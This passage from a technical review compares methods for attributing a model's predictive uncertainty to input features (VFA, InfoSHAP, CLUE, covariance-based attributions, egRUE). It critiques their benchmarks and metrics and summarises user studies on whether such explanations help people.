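They also need a model that predicts the outputs jointly, and many recent forecasting models don't. Baron and colleagues point out that several leading models, including a faster version of Chronos, predict a separate distribution for each time step. *PathFM* (2026) turns the separate forecasts of the newer Chronos-2 into paths in two ways, by sampling each step independently or by using the same quantile at every step. Each step has the same distribution either way, but the total correlation is zero with independent steps and infinite with a shared quantile. A cross-component score for such paths would reflect the sampling rule rather than the model. PathFM itself generates whole paths, so the games could be applied to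 it directly.

The hierarchy doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty unless the model does, for example through Monte Carlo dropout. Without that separation, disagreement within an ensemble can look like dependence between outputs in the cross-component score. Suppose every member predicts two independent outputs, each with a variance of 1, but the members' means differ by a shift that is the same for both outputs and has a variance of 1 across the ensemble. In the combined forecast, each output has a variance of 2 and their correlation is 0.5. For normal distributions, that is a total correlation of 0.14 nats, which would disappear if more data removed the disagreement.

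Computation grows with both the number of features and the length of the forecast. Even with six players, the electricity experiment used 64 subsets, 25 fill-ins for each subset and 1,000 paths per fill-in, or 1.6 million simulated days to explain one forecast.

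## How the methods compare in tests

Most of the methods were tested by their inventors, who chose different data, competing methods and measures of success. Bley and colleagues compared nine methods by feature flipping, but only for uncertainty measured as disagreement within ensembles or between dropout passes. In 2025, Iversen and colleagues tested whether three kinds of method could find features known to cause noise. In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues applied eight metrics to one family of methods. The results depend at least as much on the uncertainty estimator and the metric as on the rule for dividing the uncertainty.

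### Finding known sources of noise

The method that Iversen and colleagues propose, variance feature attribution (VFA), has two steps. It first gives a regression network a second output, so that the network predicts a variance σ² as well as a mean μ. It then applies an ordinary explanation method to the variance. A network that has already been trained needs only an extra column of weights in its last layer and some further training. For each training case, the network minimizes

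$$\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

If the predicted mean misses the outcome by 2, this loss is 4.00 for a predicted variance of 1, 2.39 for a variance of 4, and 3.02 for a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error, so the network learns how large its squared errors tend to be. Training can be unstable with this loss, so Iversen and colleagues start with the ordinary squared error and switch to this loss later.

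VFA explains only aleatoric uncertainty, and the VFA paper recommends using it alongside methods for epistemic uncertainty. Errors from a poor fit also end up in the predicted variance, as they do in InfoSHAP's two-model procedure.

The main test uses 75 independent, standard normal features. The mean of the outcome depends on 70 of them. The other five determine the standard deviation of the noise through their values, squares and products. The networks were trained on 32,000 cases and tested on 1,500. Iversen and colleagues also added five such noise features to three real datasets, on red wine, aircraft control (Ailerons) and law students (LSAT). In a simple version, the standard deviation of the noise is the absolute sum of the five features. A complex version uses squares and products, as in the main test, and repeats every training case 50 times with fresh noise.

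They compared VFA with CLUE and with their own implementation of InfoSHAP. The table shows the average share of the five noise features that appear among the five highest scores for a single case:

| Data and noise | VFA with SHAP | InfoSHAP | CLUE | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine, simple | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Red wine, complex | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Ailerons, simple | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
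| Ailerons, complex | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| LSAT, simple | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.54 | up to 0.56 |
| LSAT, complex | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.49 | up to 0.56 |
| Artificial, simple | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Artificial, complex | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

VFA with SHAP was best or tied for best in every comparison. Both it and InfoSHAP use Shapley values, so the gap between them comes mainly from what they explain. VFA explained the variance output of a neural network, while InfoSHAP explained its second model, which here was made of boosted trees.

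That second model learns from logarithms of squared errors, which wastes data. If the noise is normal, the logarithm of a squared error equals log σ² plus a random term with a variance of about 4.9. In the simplest case, where σ is the same for every input, averaging n of these logarithms estimates log σ² with a variance of 4.9/n. Minimizing the loss above gives a variance of about 2/n, so InfoSHAP's second model would need roughly two and a half times as many cases for the same precision. This may explain why InfoSHAP caught up on Ailerons and LSAT when every training case appeared 50 times, although the type of noise changed as well. VFA also benefited because the noise was normal, as its loss assumes.

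CLUE did no better than guessing on the artificial data. Its autoencoder has to compress the input, but 75 independent features contain no pattern it can use. The decoder therefore probably altered every feature a little, and these errors would hide the changes that lower the uncertainty. For the 200 most uncertain cases together, 85 percent of the noise features were among CLUE's top five, but they received only 8 percent of the total score, barely more than their 7 percent share of the features. For the 200 most certain cases, only 2 percent were in the top five. CLUE searches for changes that make a prediction more certain, so it has little to find when the model is already certain.

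Over the same groups of cases, VFA with SHAP always ranked all five noise features highest and gave them 54 to 62 percent of the total score. InfoSHAP typically found three of the five and gave them 10 or 11 percent.

#### Digits for the mean and the noise

For images, Iversen and colleagues built MNIST+U, a set of 500,000 pictures with two handwritten digits each. The white digit is the mean of the outcome and the grey digit is its standard deviation. If the white digit is 7 and the grey one is 2, the outcome is 7 plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. A good explanation of the uncertainty should highlight the grey digit. The shares of the total score were:

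| Method | Grey digit (noise) | White digit (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| VFA with LRP | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| VFA with SHAP | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| CLUE | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| VFA with integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Here InfoSHAP did about as well as VFA with SHAP, and the choice of explanation method mattered most. With integrated gradients, VFA gave most of the score to the wrong digit. LRP was clearly best on images but found only 61 percent of the noise features in the complex wine data, compared with 90 percent for SHAP. Iversen and colleagues advise choosing the explanation method by testing it on validation data.

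#### Faithfulness and robustness

They also added random noise to the three features with the highest scores and measured how much less closely the predicted uncertainty tracked the squared errors. On Ailerons, the rank correlation between the two fell by 0.17 for VFA with SHAP, 0.10 for InfoSHAP and 0.025 for CLUE. On red wine, which has only 1,599 cases, the correlation hardly changed for any method. Part of the gap between VFA and InfoSHAP may come from the models, because a weak correlation has less room to fall than a strong one.

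The robustness test measured how far the scores move when the input changes slightly. VFA with SHAP or integrated gradients generally did best. But this measure scales with the scores, so multiplying every score by 10 would make a method look ten times less robust. VFA's scores are in units of variance, InfoSHAP's are on a logarithmic scale, and CLUE's are changes in the features, so the comparison means little.

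#### What known noise features can establish

When a method fails to find known noise features, the fault may lie in its uncertainty estimator rather than its attribution. Only a comparison in which every method uses the same estimator, such as the one between VFA's three explanation methods, tests the attribution itself.

A good result is also limited evidence that a method works. One measure is the share of the score that falls on the five noise features, and a method could get a perfect result on it by giving all the credit to just one of them. Neither accuracy measure takes the sign into account, so a method could report that a feature lowers the uncertainty when it raises it, without being penalized. The measures also don't test whether a method can explain epistemic uncertainty.

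Small games allow a stricter test, because a computer can calculate exact Shapley values. Besides tic-tac-toe, Farhadyar and colleagues used Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 board, which has 65,536 subsets of squares. They calculated the exact values from each network's own predictions for full boards, so that errors in those predictions would not count as errors in the explanation.

Their method learns a probability distribution over the hidden squares. They compared it with an agent that learns to predict the result directly from partly hidden boards, and with a separate network that imitates an ordinary agent on such boards. For inherent uncertainty in Minesweeper, their method had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the exact values, compared with 0.68 for the direct agent and 0.64 for the imitator. For observational uncertainty in tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the direct agent's correlation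 was 0.21 lower than their method's, and the imitator's was 0.11 lower than their method's.

They then replaced all the learned estimates for partly hidden boards with averages over matching boards from a sample of 10,000. The methods' correlations now differed by at most 0.06, so most of the earlier gap came from how well each method handled missing features. Rank correlations don't show whether the sizes of the scores are right, and the test doesn't cover epistemic uncertainty.

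### Eight metrics for the covariance method

Schiller and colleagues started from a list of twelve desirable properties of explanations, which Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, compiled for explanations of predictions. They adapted four to uncertainty and added a fifth, conveyance:

- **Correctness:** the scores reflect how the model arrives at its uncertainty. The metric is feature flipping.
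- **Consistency:** repeating the calculation with different random numbers gives similar scores. Two metrics compare the repeats, by cosine similarity and by rank correlation.
- **Continuity:** similar inputs get similar scores. The metric is the largest relative change in the scores for a small relative change in the input.
- **Compactness:** a few features get most of the score. The metric is the entropy of the scores after rescaling them to sum to 1.
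- **Conveyance:** an increase in uncertainty shows up in the scores of the features responsible. One metric alters a feature and checks whether it rises in rank. Two others compare the scores with a theoretical approximation, again by cosine similarity and by rank correlation.

For Monte Carlo dropout, the approximation predicts the score of feature i from the network's hidden units:

$$u_i \approx p(1-p)\sum_j a_j^2\left(\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial a_j}\right)^2$$

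Here p is the probability of switching off a unit, a_j is the output of unit j, and e_i is the feature's score in the explanation of the prediction. Suppose p is 0.1 and two units have outputs of 2 and 1. Suppose also that the feature's score changes by 0.5 when the first output increases by 1, and by 1 when the second does. The approximation is then 0.09 × (4 × 0.25 + 1 × 1) = 0.18. Agreement with this approximation shows that the scores follow the mechanics of dropout, but it doesn't show that dropout's uncertainty estimate is right.

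All the methods in the study are versions of the covariance method by Bley and colleagues in its diagonal form, applied to repeated predictions by one network. The versions differ in how they explain a prediction and in whether they switch off random units (dropout) or random weights (dropconnect). For red and white wine quality, the network had 11 features, and for handwritten digits, it had 784 pixels. Schiller and colleagues repeated both experiments on five splits of the data, with 100 test cases each. The wine results with dropout were:

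| Metric | Better if | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | Low | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Repeatability (cosine) | High | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability (rank) | High | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Relative change of scores | Low | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Entropy of scores | Low | 1.704 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Rank improvement | High | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
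| Match with approximation (cosine) | High | 0.916 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Match with approximation (rank) | High | 0.899 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

LRP and Gradient × Input had results similar to those of integrated gradients on most metrics.

With sampled Shapley values, the order of the features was essentially random. Calculating the scores again gave an unrelated order, even though the two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.964. Cosine similarity is high for any two lists of roughly equal positive numbers. For example, (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a rank correlation of −0.5. The scores in the test were nearly equal, since their entropy was 2.378 and the maximum for 11 features is 2.398.

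This failure was predictable, because the covariance method counts sampling error as uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues included the two sampling methods to see whether the metrics would detect the problem.

The result is therefore not evidence against InfoSHAP, which the study did not include. InfoSHAP calculates Shapley values of the uncertainty itself, so sampling errors make its scores vary around the correct value instead of adding their variance to the scores. In the benchmark by Bley and colleagues, sampled Shapley values of the ensemble's variance did reasonably well.

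Two of the metrics barely reflected the problem. Sampled Shapley values scored best on continuity, and their feature-flipping score was only 9 percent worse than that of integrated gradients. The continuity result may be a side effect of the nearly equal scores. An increase of 0.02 triples a score of 0.01 but raises a score of 1.01 by only about 2 percent, so methods that give some features scores close to zero tend to look unstable. Schiller and colleagues found that a few extreme cases dominated the continuity averages.

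### Altering a feature on purpose

To measure conveyance, Schiller and colleagues moved one wine feature at a time to four standard deviations above its average. If its rank was r before the change and r′ afterwards, the rank improvement is

$$\mathrm{RRI} = \frac{r - r'}{r}$$

A feature that rises from fourth to first place scores 0.75, but one that falls from first to fourth scores −3. Because of this asymmetry, zero is not a neutral result. If each of 11 features is altered in turn, the average score is 0.73 when the altered feature always comes first, −0.65 when its new rank is random, and −2.02 when it always comes last.

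Compared with these values, the wine scores indicate that integrated gradients (0.719) ranked the altered feature first almost every time. Sampled Shapley values (−0.498) gave it a rank close to random, and LIME (−2.012) almost always ranked it last.

For the digits, Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of 25 random patches in each image. The average was negative under every method, between −0.14 and −0.44, so they conclude that the altered pixels unexpectedly lost importance. But if each of the 784 pixels has its own rank, random reordering would give an average of about −2.6. Every method did considerably better than that, and a few pixels that fell from the top ranks could outweigh many that rose in the average.

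The method may also make such falls unavoidable. Inverting a patch turns white pixels black, and if black has the value zero, Gradient × Input gives those pixels a score of zero for every prediction, so they drop to the bottom of the ranking however uncertain the network has become. On the wine data, the change usually moves features away from zero, which tends to increase their scores. Multiplying by the input value could therefore explain both the good results on wine and the poor ones on digits.

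A planted change is also a valid test only if the model becomes less certain about the altered input, and a dropout network may not. If the uncertainty stays the same, a faithful explanation should not attribute it to the altered feature, and so would fail the test. Planted changes therefore test the uncertainty estimator and the explanation together, as known noise features do. It would help to report how much the uncertainty rose and to leave out cases where it did not.

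### Why feature flipping can mislead

Feature flipping seems to avoid this difficulty because it looks directly at the model's uncertainty. But replacing a feature can create new uncertainty.

Suppose a model has an uncertainty of 0.6 bits about a patient because the patient's weight is unusually high. Replacing the weight with a typical value removes this cause but raises the uncertainty to 0.8 bits, because the patient also has a very large waist and the training data contain nobody with that waist and a typical weight. Replacing the patient's hair colour leaves the uncertainty at 0.6 bits. In a test that rewards lower uncertainty after the top-ranked feature is replaced, an explanation that ranks hair colour first would therefore score better than one that correctly ranks weight first.

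The wine results suggest that this happens in practice. With dropout, every method had a feature-flipping score above 1. If the scores are relative to the starting uncertainty, as the paper's discussion implies, replacing features made the network less certain on average. Schiller and colleagues suggest that removing highly uncertain features can introduce new sources of uncertainty, and that small changes look large in relative terms when the initial uncertainty is low.

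The same objection applies to tests of ordinary explanations. Nauta and colleagues report the criticism that deleting features, such as by setting them to zero, can create inputs unlike the training data. In experiments on photographs, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that how quickly a prediction collapses depends on how scattered the removed pixels are, as well as on the information they contain. If one method highlights isolated pixels and another highlights a solid patch, removing those pixels therefore damages the image in different ways, even if they are equally important.

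One remedy is to draw replacement values that fit the remaining features. Bley and colleagues did this, as did Schiller and colleagues for the wine data, so the remedy evidently does not always work. For images, Schiller and colleagues blurred the pixels instead.

Schiller and colleagues also tested the reliability of each metric. In one check, they measured how consistently different test cases ranked the methods, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Feature flipping scored 0.85 on wine but only 0.26 on digits. Rank improvement scored 0.62 on wine and 0.03 on digits, so which method scored best on digits depended almost entirely on the image. Agreement with the theoretical approximation, measured by rank, was more stable (0.86 on wine and 0.85 on digits), but this metric applies only to the covariance method.

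The metrics for conveyance also give inconsistent results. On the wine dataset, the correlation between rank improvement and agreement with the approximation was close to zero (−0.11 to 0.09). Schiller and colleagues conclude that the two metrics capture different aspects of conveyance, but they may not measure a common property.

Dropconnect had better feature-flipping scores than dropout on both datasets. On the digits dataset, the difference (about 0.50 against 0.75) was far larger than any between explanation methods. But Schiller and colleagues used dropconnect only in the last layer and dropout in all the fully connected layers, so the two techniques were not tested under equal conditions.

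### Reconstruction errors in medical data

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, avoid the problem of dividing up an existing uncertainty estimate by building the estimate from feature scores. A decoder learns to reconstruct the input from the prediction network's internal code. If it reconstructs a patient's data poorly, the patient is probably unlike those in the training data, and the prediction may be unreliable. The method, called egRUE, weights each feature's reconstruction error by the feature's importance for the prediction:

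$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|$$

Here x̂_j is the reconstructed value. The weights ω_j add up to 1 and come from expected gradients, a method that averages slopes of the prediction over training cases. If three features have errors of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, their scores are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.03, and the uncertainty is the sum, 0.20. The second feature contributes most, although the first has the largest error.

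The method's scores add up to the uncertainty by definition. Wang, Duell and colleagues prove that a feature with no influence on the prediction always gets a score of zero, and they present this as an advantage. But it means that in a regression network that predicts only the mean, every feature that affects only the noise gets zero. These features would include Z in Watson and colleagues' example and all five noise features in Iversen and colleagues' artificial data.

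The experiments use four datasets, covering lung cancer, colorectal cancer, retinal scans and blood cells. On all four, egRUE was best or tied for best at identifying wrong predictions, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.93. The test sets for the two image tasks included pictures from other collections, which suits a method that detects unfamiliar inputs. On lung cancer, weighting the errors raised the correlation between uncertainty and the prediction's loss from 0.59 to 0.69.

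The evidence for the explanations is weaker. Wang, Duell and colleagues removed the features with the highest uncertainty scores, retrained the model, and measured how well it still predicted colorectal cancer. Retraining avoids the unfamiliar inputs that feature flipping creates. The AUC stayed higher and more stable with egRUE's ranking than with a ranking by unweighted errors. They interpret this as evidence that egRUE identifies uncertain features better. But a ranking that put irrelevant features first would also do well, because removing them doesn't make the model's predictions worse.

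In a second test, on blood cells, they removed between 10 and 90 percent of the features and measured the area under the accuracy curve. It was 0.148 for egRUE and between 0.133 and 0.144 for three variants that calculate the weights with other methods. For egRUE, this is an average accuracy of about 15 to 19 percent, depending on how they scaled the area. Always guessing the largest of the eight classes would be correct for 19.5 percent of the dataset, so the network was close to guessing whichever ranking was used. Neither test included CLUE, InfoSHAP or VFA.

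One case shows how a doctor might use the scores. The model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. More than half of the uncertainty (0.48 of 0.92) came from the feature "smoker", which can only be yes or no. An oncologist said one would need to know how much he smokes. This sensible suggestion came from the oncologist's own knowledge, because the score shows only that the decoder had trouble reconstructing an important feature.

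### Whether explanations help people

Wang, Duell and colleagues also asked five medical experts to judge nine classifications of blood cells. The experts first saw the image, the prediction and its uncertainty, and said how much they agreed. They then saw the explanation of the uncertainty and said whether it had changed their confidence.

Before seeing the explanation, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The explanations tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions the model was uncertain about. When the model was wrong but certain, the effect was mixed, and confidence rose in four of 15 responses. In all four, the experts said the explanation matched their own doubts about the cell, so an explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer by seeming reasonable.

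The study has only 45 responses. It also didn't compare the explanation with another kind, so some of the effect might have come from looking at the image a second time. CLUE's user study compared several explanations, but it measured whether people could predict the network's certainty, not whether they made better decisions.

In *Show me the evidence*, a larger study of decisions, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online workers a language model's verdicts on whether claims were true. Each participant saw eight claims, each with the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or recommend more research. Some saw a written explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted. Others saw an explanation of the verdict, or just the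 verdict and percentage again.

In every group, participants said the documents were the most useful source, regardless of whether the model was right or how certain it was. They relied on the documents less when they had a written explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Participants who trusted the system less relied more on the documents. The explanations were sentences rather than feature scores, and Warren and colleagues had edited them for clarity, so the results may not apply to a chart of Shapley values.
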